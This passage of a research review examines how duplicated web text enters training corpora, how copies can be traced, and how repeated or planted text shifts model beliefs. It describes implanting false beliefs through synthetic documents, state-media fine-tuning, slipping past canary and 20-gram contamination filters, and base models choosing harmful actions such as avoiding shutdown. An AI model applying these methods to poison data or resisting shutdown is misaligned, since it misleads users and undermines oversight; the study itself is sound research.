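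Rereading still lowered scores. A 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens scored 48.9 on the 22 tasks when those tokens came from ten passes over a smaller sample of DCLM-baseline, and 55.0 when they came from one pass over fresh text from the same corpus. Doubling the weight decay, a setting that discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely, raised the ten-pass score to 52.3. Repeating every document equally often seems to do less harm than the natural pattern, in which a few documents have enormous numbers of copies, although Fang's team tested the two on models of different sizes.

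When good text is scarce, repeating it selectively works better than keeping whatever copies the crawl contained. In another test, Fang's team had 280 billion tokens, including natural duplicates, and needed 138 billion. The model scored 41.2 on the 22 tasks when the team used each document up to five times, depending on its quality score, and 34.1 when they left the duplicates as they were.

These scores measure only the knowledge that the benchmarks test, and Fang's team acknowledges that filtering may remove other knowledge. Exam questions don't cover what a village council decided in March, so a model trained without any council minutes would score just as well. A page that a filter discards may be the only source for facts like these.

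## Can a copied passage be traced to its source?

Dataset builders can usually tell which address the crawler fetched a copied passage from, but not whether that page published it first. Lists of known domains and searches of the full text both narrow down the candidates, but neither shows which one published first. A publisher who marked the text beforehand has a better chance of proving that they did.

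### Addresses and crawl dates

FineWeb-Edu records each document's exact URL and collection date, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a search of 443 million FineWeb documents for output from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. The search found one page of it, with a timestamp that matched a Common Crawl capture to the second. Such a match shows exactly when the crawler fetched the page, but not who wrote the text.

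Crawl dates don't give the order of publication either, because the crawler may reach a mirror before the original. Suppose the forum post and its three scraper copies are all online, and each has an even chance of capture in every snapshot. In the first snapshot that contains any of them, the chance that the forum's own page is missing is

(1/2 − 1/16) / (1 − 1/16) = 7/15 ≈ 47%.

If the snapshot contains only copies of the forum post, the earliest record has a scraper's address. The chance that it contains only the forum's page is 1 in 15. Otherwise it contains both the post and at least one copy, and the fetch times show only which address the crawler visited first.

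A publication date would help identify the source, but few pages have one, and a scraper can put any date on a copy. Deduplication also makes tracing harder because it discards most of the copies' URLs. Anyone who wants to trace a passage should therefore start from the full duplicate cluster or the raw crawl rather than the finished corpus.

### Matching by domain

The simplest way to measure how much text came from a particular kind of publisher is to list the publishers' domains and count the documents from them. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) did this for state media in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* and called the resulting dataset WorldStateMedia. They started from State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control each outlet. They used a language model to list possible web addresses for the outlets' newspapers, channels and stations, then checked them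 by hand. The final list has 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets.

The team then extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb2. After dropping countries and languages with few pages, it had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Many are repeated crawls, and keeping one article per address leaves 58 million. Nearly all of the reduction is in English, from 79 million articles to 21 million, because FineWeb's builders removed duplicates only within each snapshot. In a sample of 3,000 articles with repeated addresses, 59% were identical and the rest differed slightly in headers, footers or layout.

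State media supplied only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, but 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. The Uyghur collection has only 166,000 pages, so about 30,000 of them came from state media. The list of state media outlets ranges from the BBC to RT and includes the US-funded Radio Free Asia, so the Uyghur figure does not measure Chinese state media alone.

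A domain list misses every copy on an unlisted domain. If a blog reposts an article from Xinhua, China's state news agency, the copy counts as ordinary blog text. Li, Haider and colleagues caution that outlets that changed domains may be under-represented in older crawls, but copies on unlisted sites are probably a bigger gap. When Waight and colleagues (2026) searched for Chinese state media by matching text rather than domains, only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. The WorldStateMedia shares are best read as minimum estimates of how much of the data is text that state media have published.

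A listed domain also doesn't prove who wrote an article. One of the dataset's sample articles comes from *The Peninsula*, a newspaper in Qatar, and reports from London on Manchester United's draw in the FA Cup. It reads like a news agency report, which many other papers may have printed too.

### Matching by text

Searching for the text itself can find copies at any web address. Infini-gram, a search engine for training data, searches using a suffix array, the same kind of sorted list that Lee and colleagues used to find repeated passages. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used Infini-gram to link answers from the Allen Institute's OLMo models to the models' training data, which holds 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

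For each position in an answer, OLMoTrace looks up the rest of the answer in the sorted list. The whole text is rarely there, but the longest match must be next to the place where it would belong. In the sorted suffixes of "banana", for example, "nab" would fall between "na" and "nana", so its longest match is "na". One lookup per position is therefore enough. The program discards matches that lie inside longer ones and ranks the others by

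P = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ),

where p(t) is the share of the training data that token t makes up. A low P means that a passage is long, unusual or both. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the data give 10⁻¹⁰, while three that each make up a millionth give 10⁻¹⁸, so the shorter passage ranks higher. For an average answer of 458 tokens, the program keeps 23 passages and finds up to ten documents for each, all in about 4.5 seconds.

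When more than ten documents contain a passage, OLMoTrace picks ten at random. If a thousand pages contain a sentence and only one is the original, the user has a 1% chance of seeing the original.

A match proves that the training data contained those words at that address. Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that the page caused the model's answer, or that the answer is true. The model could have learned the words from any copy, or from several. Influence functions estimate more directly how much each training document affected an answer, but they take too much computation for trillions of tokens.

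The lack of a match proves even less, because small changes can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower, on a 100-point scale that rewards ranking the true source near the top. Each new name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share.

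Some indexes tolerate such changes better. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) used Elasticsearch, a search engine that allows approximate matches, to index 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, an open Swiss model. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes an earlier index of FineWeb2 text in four languages. That index stores each page's address and answers every query in under two seconds. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) covers a Common Crawl snapshot as well as finished corpora, so it can find copies that a corpus builder would have removed.

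Once a search has found the copies, their differences can rule some of them out as the source. The third scraper's version of the forum post lacks the last paragraph, which the other three versions have, so it can't be the only source for any of them. The other three are identical, so comparing them doesn't show which came first. A byline or a link back to the forum might, but someone would have to open the pages to check.

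### Marks placed in the text

A publisher who expects copying can mark a text before releasing it, for example with a canary string, a unique run of characters marking a document for exclusion from training. The best-known one belongs to BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models. Developers can filter out documents that contain the string, and outsiders can check whether a model reproduces it.

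*Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that five models, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, have reproduced the canary string. This shows that the string was in their training data, but not necessarily that the tests were, since blog posts about evaluations also contain it. According to the post, Google chooses to exclude benchmarks by other methods instead of filtering on canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considers these methods stronger because they look for the test questions, so they also work on copies without the string.

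Anthropic does filter on canaries. According to a passage from Claude Opus 4's system card that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the company also began adding them to its published transcripts after the model absorbed details from an earlier safety paper. It is unclear how the BIG-bench string still reached Claude Opus 4.5. It may have come from a page that prints the string with a space or line break in it, which an exact-match filter would miss.

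Copyright traps are made-up passages that an owner hides in a work to test later whether a model trained on it. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted traps into books used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. With long traps repeated many times, their test reached an AUC of 0.75, meaning it would rank a trap from the training data above an unused one 75% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time, so a single trap is weak evidence.

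Repetition makes traps detectable, but it also makes them easier for deduplication to find and remove. Shilov and colleagues therefore proposed varying each repeat slightly. In their later measurements, a repeat with a tenth of its tokens replaced had about 0.6 times the effect of an exact one, so 1,000 varied repeats would have the effect of roughly 600 exact ones. Few of the varied repeats would share the unbroken run of 50 tokens that a search for repeated passages needs.

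*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes a test with a known error rate. The owner of a set of documents picks one string at random from many and adds it to the documents. Later the owner compares how well a model predicts that string with how well it predicts the others. If the model never trained on the documents, the added string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best predicted of 1,000 strings.

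However, detection needs many copies. In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, the team could reliably detect strings that occurred at least 90 times in the training data. The forum post's forty records would be too few, even before deduplication. The team also tried replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. *LexiMark* (2025) describes a less visible mark, which replaces the least predictable words in a sentence with rarer synonyms.

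A site can also show each visitor slightly different text. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites with ten changeable details each, such as a person's home town, and showed each crawler its own set. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites and used the details in the answers to identify which crawlers had supplied the chatbots. The experiment covered pages that chatbots looked up, not training data, but the same method would work on scrapers. If the forum showed each visitor a slightly different version of a post, it could tell which visit a copy came from. This would prove which site copied the other, which crawl dates and text comparison often can't do.

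Any mark has to get through text extraction before it can reach a model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) reports a test of visible canaries with the software that prepares web pages for AI agents. Ordinary extraction tools kept nearly all of them. When a language model did the extraction, each of the eight most durable canaries still survived more than 60% of the time. The rest of this table follows from how the marks and the methods work:

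| Mark | Scraper copies only part of the page | Text extraction | Deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible canary string | Lost if it is in the part left out | Usually survives | Survives if a marked copy is kept |
| Trap with exact repeats | Fewer repeats remain | Survives if visible | Search for repeated passages can delete it |
| Trap with varied repeats | Fewer repeats remain | Survives if visible | Mostly survives |
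| Lookalike letters | Survive in the copied part | Lost if the builder standardises characters | Survive if a marked copy is kept |
| Synonyms | Survive in the copied part | Survive | Survive if a marked copy is kept |

All of these marks survive when a scraper copies the whole page word for word, but a thorough paraphrase would remove nearly all of them.

### How copies undo opt-outs

A robots.txt file covers only a site's own addresses, and *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that owners can't opt a work out everywhere it appears.

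In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed from FineWeb-Edu every document from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the corpus by 8%. The share of documents containing a 50-gram that also appeared on a nytimes.com page fell from 0.354% to 0.267%. The team inspected the remaining matches and found that many were republished articles. The first figure presumably includes the newspaper's own pages. If so, and if the number of documents also fell by about 8%, matching pages on other sites originally outnumbered the newspaper's own by more than two to one. Some of those pages may only quote an article.

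The same test on other sites shows why the direction of copying matters. For medicalxpress.com, a health news site, the rate fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%. The site had republished the matching text from elsewhere, so blocking the site would not be expected to remove that text.

Fan and colleagues also trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. The average score over ten general tests was 42.5 with the blocked sites and 42.8 without them. Removing another 1,158 news publishers gave an average of 42.6, and scores on questions about recent or political facts did not drop. The team attributes the lack of a drop partly to other sites republishing the news. But models this small may be too weak to show a loss. Respecting the opt-outs reduced how much copyrighted text the models memorised.

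An opt-out can also fail because of an older capture. Common Crawl follows the rules in force on the day of the crawl and keeps pages it collected before an owner changed those rules. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 come from domains that now block Common Crawl from those same pages. For chatbots that search the web, Seiden and colleagues found that blocking crawlers, or even taking a site offline, had little effect once the site had been indexed.

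Reliable publishers opt out more often than unreliable ones, so their text is more likely to appear in training data only as copies from other sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets rated high for factual accuracy blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a similar gap, with 60.0% of reputable news sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites blocking at least one AI crawler.

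WorldStateMedia reports that, among English state-media pages in a corpus, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from about 78% in mid-2024 to 93% in 2025, mainly because independent outlets had opted out. The 93% depends partly on how outlets are classified, and applying the 2022 ratings to every year gives 82%. Both figures are based on web addresses, so some of the independent outlets' reporting may still be in the corpus if other sites republished it.

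Blocking a domain has the same weakness when a dataset builder does it. The post about canary strings is on both LessWrong and GreaterWrong, a separate site that displays LessWrong's posts. A builder who excluded only LessWrong's domain could still collect the post from GreaterWrong.

### How removed test sets return

Developers try to keep test questions out of training data so that scores measure ability rather than memory. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) describes three filters. One removes documents with five or more exact question-and-answer pairs, another removes documents that share more than 40% of their 20-grams with a test, and the third looks for canary strings. Reworded questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, still got through, along with official solutions and answers written by models.

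In one transcript, the model's working led to 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer. Anthropic takes this as a sign of memorisation.

It takes little rewording to get past a 20-gram filter. If a copy changes each token with probability p, the expected share of 20-grams that stay intact is

(1 − p)²⁰,

which falls below 40% once p exceeds about 4.5%. One changed word in twenty is enough.

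Even one copy of a test left in the training data can distort the results. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with different numbers of copies of MATH, a test made up of mathematics problems. With a single copy, models could get a lower error on the test than the team estimated they could ever reach by training on data without it.

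Canary strings fail when a copy omits them, as the LessWrong commenter ricardo pimentel has pointed out. How often this happens is unknown, but it could happen to the forum post if the hobbyist ended it with a canary string. Two scrapers would copy the whole post, while the third would cut the last 30 words, including the string. A filter on the string would then remove thirty of the forty records and leave the ten with the advertisement.

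The outcome depends on the order of the steps. With FineWeb's MinHash setting, the altered copy has a 58% chance of matching the others. For a snapshot that contains all four pages, the chance that the unmarked copy stays in the corpus is:

| Procedure | Chance that the unmarked copy stays |
|---|---|
| Filter on the string, then remove duplicates | 100% |
| Remove duplicates, keep a random copy, then filter on the string | 56% |
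| Remove every duplicate cluster in which any copy has the string | 42% |

Anthropic says it drops both single documents and "collections of associated documents" that contain canaries. If those collections included duplicate clusters, its filter would work as in the last row. But removing whole clusters would let anyone get a page excluded by reposting it with a canary attached.

### Training with source labels

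Builders could keep some record of where text came from by attaching a source to each document during training. Fan and colleagues describe one such method, source-aware training, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2024 so that a model could attribute its output to particular documents. Liu and colleagues list it among the methods that nobody had yet scaled to trillions of tokens.

A model that can identify the source of a claim doesn't necessarily give more weight to better sources. It might correctly attribute a claim to an advertiser's site and still repeat it as fact. Researchers could test this by training several models on the same contradictory claims, swapping the source labels between models, and checking whether the answers change.

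The WorldStateMedia experiments offer indirect evidence from retrieval, where a model reads documents while answering. Li, Haider and colleagues asked four models 720 questions about which country disputed territories belong to. Supplying Wikipedia articles brought the answers closer to the reference answers in 7 of 8 settings. Supplying state media moved them further away in 8 of 16 settings and closer in only 2. The reference answers came from Wikipedia, which made the first result more likely. Still, the models evidently did not ignore the state media. The team varied the documents but not their labels, so a clear label might have made the models more cautious.

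Source labels also reproduce errors in the crawl. If a builder keeps a scraper's copy of the forum post, the label names the scraper instead of the forum. A model that had learned to give less weight to scraper sites would then give less weight to the hobbyist's answer, and a filter that admits only trusted sources would discard it. Listing every address in the duplicate cluster would at least include the forum, if the crawler had captured it.

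## Does repeated text change what a model asserts?

Repeated text can change what a model asserts if the model trains on enough of it. In experiments, models trained on thousands of documents making the same false claim can learn to repeat the claim, apply it in other tasks and defend it in an argument. The effect of repetition in an ordinary web crawl is less certain, because any one claim makes up a tiny part of the corpus and is often contradicted elsewhere in it. There is much less evidence on unread pages, because none of these experiments varies how many people read a text while keeping the text the same.

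### How researchers test belief

"Belief" here means a claim that a model asserts, or rates as more likely, across differently worded questions. A single answer is weak evidence, because rewording the question can change it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took 239 policy statements from European voting-advice tools, put each to a model in 72 forms, some negated or reversed, and sampled 30 answers to each form. A model that always takes the same side scores 1 or −1, and one that agrees and disagrees equally often scores 0.

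Researchers can also compare the probabilities that a model assigns to a true statement and a false one. This can mislead when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose half the pages about an espresso machine say to descale it every three months, and the other half give ten different wrong intervals in equal numbers. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer 50% and each wrong answer 5%. It would pass every pairwise test without having any preference for the right answer. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoids the problem by comparing the right answer with all the wrong ones together:

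share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false)).

The espresso model would score exactly 0.5.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, add harder tests. One of their false claims is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. After training a model on the claim, they ask it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and check which temperature the answer assumes. They tell the model that its recent training included something false and ask what it actually believes. They also have a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they train simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to see whether the model represents the claim the way it represents true statements.

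In Slocum's experiments, models used claims supplied only in a prompt to do tasks, but often dropped them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar weakness even in models trained to treat the facts listed in their prompts as true. If a model defends a false claim through a long argument, the claim probably came from its training.

### Chinese state media in training data

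*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces repeated Chinese state media text from real training data to the answers of commercial models. The team collected 530,694 newspaper articles that appear to follow scripts from the central government. Party and commercial newspapers both print these scripts, so the same text can appear in many places. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping.

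It then searched for matching text in CulturaX, a multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, even though the corpus's builders had already removed duplicates. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.3% to 24.0% matched, depending on the keyword.

A match required a score of only 0.2 on a 0-to-1 measure of shared five-word sequences. Two research assistants checked pairs just above that threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying. Most matched pages share only some passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, and many combine several unrelated texts. Waight's team thinks that standard official phrasing, spread across the Chinese web, accounts for more of the matches than scripted articles do.

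Known government or news domains account for 12% of the matches, not far above their share of all Chinese documents in the corpus, about 8%. The ten domains with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. The team's domain list is incomplete, so both shares may be somewhat higher.

Waight's team also reports about 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio counts matching text on any site, but counts Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own domain and so leaves out copies elsewhere. When the team matched Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12, which is the fairer figure.

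The team tested whether commercial models had trained on state media by checking how well they could recite it. It selected the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state media from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words, and counted a close copy of the rest as memorised. GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a share at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The phrases they completed were very probably in the training data. But the team chose phrases that recur often, so the rates don't show how much state media the models trained on.

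### From training data to answers

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight's team further trained three versions of Llama 2 13B, an open model with very little Chinese in its original training data. They trained one on scripted news and another on unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. They trained the third on random Chinese web pages that did not match state media. The team then taught all three to follow instructions, using the same English examples, and asked them 144 questions about Chinese politics.

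After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. This figure does not measure how much more favourable the answers were. Training on the other two corpora moved answers in the same direction, but less. When the team asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on 64,000 random web pages both answered that it is. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The training also affected answers in Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese.

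The experiment probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in a normal training run. The articles came at the end of training, when text has the most influence, and the model had little other Chinese text to offset them. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the team never varied the number of copies of the same article. Scripted news may have had a larger effect than other state news because its wording is more repetitive or its content is more favourable.

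Waight's team tested commercial models by comparing their answers across languages, because any influence from Chinese state media should be strongest when people write to a model in Chinese. The team asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated each pair of answers into one language, and had nine research assistants pick the answer more favourable to China. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. When a language model judged answers from a wider set of models, the rate ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The same gap appeared with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

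The final study covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. For countries with less press freedom, models were more likely to describe the government favourably in the local language than in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were similar to those in English or slightly more critical.

The models in these audits are now old. Waight's team says it replicated the memorisation test, the Chinese–English audit and the 37-country study with the newest models available at publication. Its companion website, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, lets readers explore results from current models. The replications show that the pattern persisted in newer models, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence because the same researchers ran both sets of tests.

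### Language, culture or state media?

The audits alone could have other explanations. For example, models might give more positive answers in Chinese whatever the subject. Waight's team checked this with questions that were not about China, and the research assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 52.8% of the time, about chance level. In the 37-country study, the team replaced questions about the local government with questions about the United States and China, and found that the trend was specific to the local government.

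English text might also be unusually critical of governments that restrict the press, so the team repeated the comparison with Spanish and with Chinese in place of English. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the baseline.

It is harder to rule out that people who write in Chinese view China more favourably for reasons unrelated to state media. The best evidence against this is the Llama experiment, in which random Chinese web pages changed the answers less than scripted news did. But most random web pages aren't about politics, so we would expect them to affect political answers less. The state has also removed some criticism from the Chinese web, so these pages don't show what people would write freely. Comparing scripted with unscripted state news holds the topic constant, but the state controls both kinds of news.

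The companies' training choices matter too. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the team's questions, which could reflect its training data, its post-training or Chinese regulation. Waight's team accepts that none of its six studies is decisive alone, but argues that state influence on training data best explains them together. That is a reasonable conclusion about the direction of the effect, but the studies don't show how much the gap between languages would shrink if developers removed state media from the data.

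Ceron's team found a similar relationship in English. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the balance of opinion in the training data had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' positions. Most of these positions were already present in base models. But the balance of opinion was very similar across the pretraining corpora in the study, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between issues and can't show that a different corpus would have produced different opinions.

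### Inserting claims on purpose

Experiments that add a chosen claim to the training data give clearer evidence of cause. For each of 24 false claims, Slocum's team had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The team then trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training, on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

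The model usually accepted plausible claims and defended them in debate. It was less consistent about claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. In a separate test on Qwen 3-32B, a reasoning model, longer reasoning had almost no effect on the false beliefs.

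Models typically began to assert a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller set of documents worked about as well as training on a larger set of different ones for the same number of steps. For one of the least plausible claims, however, the model gave the false answer 50% of the time after repeated training on 2,000 documents, compared with 80% after training on 40,000 different documents.

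Training on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect questions, where the model had to apply a claim. This is consistent with the Hubble experiments, in which varied wording helped models recall biographical details.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added text during pretraining, which is closer to what happens with crawled pages. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. In some runs, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents that described AI systems behaving well or badly. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was harmful, such as avoiding shutdown. Tice's team wrote the added documents around some of these situations and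 kept others back. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action:

| Pretraining text | Situations in the added documents | Situations kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text, plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

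The documents about good behaviour had a large effect that extended to other situations, while those about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not. One possible reason is that the web already has many stories about dangerous AI but few about AI handling a difficult situation well, so the positive documents added something new.

Some of this effect survived post-training. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on the positive documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary web text. But the model pretrained on documents about bad behaviour also chose it less often than the ordinary-text model. Tice's team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. So repetition in pretraining can have a lasting effect, but post-training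 can reverse its direction.

The added text was much more concentrated in these experiments than a typical claim is in a web corpus:

| Experiment | When the model trained on the added text | Added documents | Share of training at that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues | After pretraining | 6,400 to 64,000 | All |
| Slocum and colleagues, main runs | After post-training | 40,000 | Half of the documents |
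| Tice and colleagues | Throughout pretraining | About 7.5 million | About 1% of tokens |

One per cent of a corpus the size of FineWeb is 150 billion tokens, or about 200 million documents at the average length of Tice's documents (about 740 tokens). But Tice's team wrote only about 2,800 documents of each kind for any one situation, roughly 0.0004% of their corpus. The model also trained on millions of documents about similar situations, so a few thousand documents on an isolated subject might have much less effect. None of the three experiments shows how many copies of an ordinary web page would change a model's answer.

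### Does a model count copies and ignore readers?

One could argue from these results that a model will assert a claim found on a thousand unread pages over a contrary claim found on one page with a million readers. This argument assumes that training gives the model no information about a page's audience, that the model asserts the more frequent claim, and that it does not discount weak sources.

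A large audience for a page can affect the training data, even though pretraining doesn't use reader counts. People quote popular pages and argue about them elsewhere, which creates more text about the same claims. Dataset builders also add some well-known sources, such as Wikipedia.

Frequency seems to matter a great deal. Slocum's team cites work by Kang and Choi (2023) suggesting that models resolve conflicts in their training data according to how often each claim occurs. Krestnikov tested whether models favour the truth when true and false claims are equally frequent. He trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and one false one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, measured against every possible error. When the false solutions all followed the same wrong rule, the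 correct solution's share was 48.8%, which shows no preference for the truth. Three smaller models showed no such preference in either case.

Larger models did not solve the problem. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell from about 55% to 43% when the false answers followed a pattern the models could learn. However, one of Krestnikov's other consistent rules lost to the correct answer.

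An isolated mistake on a scraped page resembles Krestnikov's random errors, because nothing else in the corpus makes it predictable. A state media system that takes the same line on every subject is more like his consistent, rule-based errors, and his results suggest that training would do little to filter it out. However, correct answers in mathematics also follow rules, whereas many ordinary facts, such as a council's opening hours, do not, so a model has no similar way to prefer the true version.

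### Do models discount weak sources?

The argument is weakest on unreliable sources. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people. One version of a person's life might appear in the style of a newspaper and another in the style of a novel, with five texts for each. They trained Llama 2 7B on both versions and checked which one it rated as more likely:

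| Favoured text | Compared with | How often the model favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper style | Novel style | 63.9% |
| Newspaper style | Social media style | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report style | Social media style | 59.1% |
| Newspaper style | Scientific report style | 50.3% |

Models therefore do discount some text that looks unreliable, and in a further test the preference for newspaper style grew with model size. But the discount is modest. As a rough illustration, suppose a 60.7% preference means that each newspaper article counts 0.607/0.393, or about 1.5 times, as much as a social media post. If ten posts contradict one article, the article's share is

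1.5 / (1.5 + 10) ≈ 13%.

The percentages are win rates, not weights, so the true figure could be quite different, but it would not take many copies to outweigh a discount of this size.

Copies may also affect which sources a model favours. In another experiment, Li's team attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, the team added neutral biographies. Nine of these agreed with the first group for every one that agreed with the second. The model came to favour the first group even for people who had no neutral biographies. The same method could reverse the preference for newspaper style over novels. If copies can supply the agreement, a network of scraper sites could make its claims more frequent and its sources look more reliable. Nobody has shown this in pretraining, and Li's team used only synthetic biographies.

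Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a similar effect with tags made of random letters. They trained a model on statements that each carried one of two tags. The first tag marked statements consistent with the rest of the data, and the second marked statements that contradicted it. When the model later trained on new tagged statements, it absorbed more from those with the first tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was greater in larger models. Real websites rarely give such a clear signal, since even a poor site publishes many true statements.

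Slocum's team found no such effect when it changed the people and institutions named in its synthetic documents. Results were about the same with well-known experts, invented experts or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the false beliefs somewhat. These findings are compatible with Li's, because Slocum's synthetic documents all supported the same claim. A model trained on two competing versions can favour the one that looks more reliable, but credibility may make little difference when thousands of documents all support one version.

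### Repetition inside a prompt

Experiments with prompts separate the effect of copies from the effect of sources more cleanly. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about a fictional person, organisation or event, and named a source for each table. The models generally preferred facts from government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

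Repeating the social media version was enough to reverse this preference. The models' preference shifted by an average of 34 percentage points when two users supplied identical tables, and by 30 points when the same user's table appeared twice. It shifted by only 6 points when a single table listed both users as its sources, which suggests the models responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the additional source.

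Instructing the models to ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original order of preference. Fine-tuning one small model and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Other tests suggest that models judge competing sources poorly. *The SMeL Test* (2025) reports that no model consistently trusted the correct source when several disagreed. Between Encyclopaedia Britannica and Reddit, GPT-4o was more likely to trust whichever came last.

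These results apply most directly to chatbots that look up web pages while answering, where several copies of one article can end up in the same prompt. They are weaker evidence about pretraining, because a model processes conflicting claims together in a prompt, but in training the copies can be billions of tokens apart, and deduplication may already have removed many of them.

### Evidence on low audience

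Another part of Schuster's work comes closest to testing whether audience size matters. When the prompt gave newspapers' circulation figures or social media users' follower counts, all the models tended to favour the more popular source. So models can use information about popularity when they have it, but the experiment doesn't show how they treat a crawled page whose text gives no sign of how many people read it.

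In the Hubble experiments, a book's popularity made little difference to memorisation, but the researchers did not test whether a model is more likely to assert claims from popular books. Waight's team did not measure audiences, and some of the articles it studied ran in newspapers with many readers. Slocum and Tice used synthetic documents that nobody had published, so their results show that text can change a model without having had any readers, but not whether the same text would have had more effect with an audience.

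None of these studies isolates the effect of having few readers. If two documents have identical text and are used the same way in training, their reader counts cannot make any difference. It is still unknown whether unread pages differ from popular ones in ways that affect training, such as their style, their chance of passing a filter, or how often other pages restate their claims.

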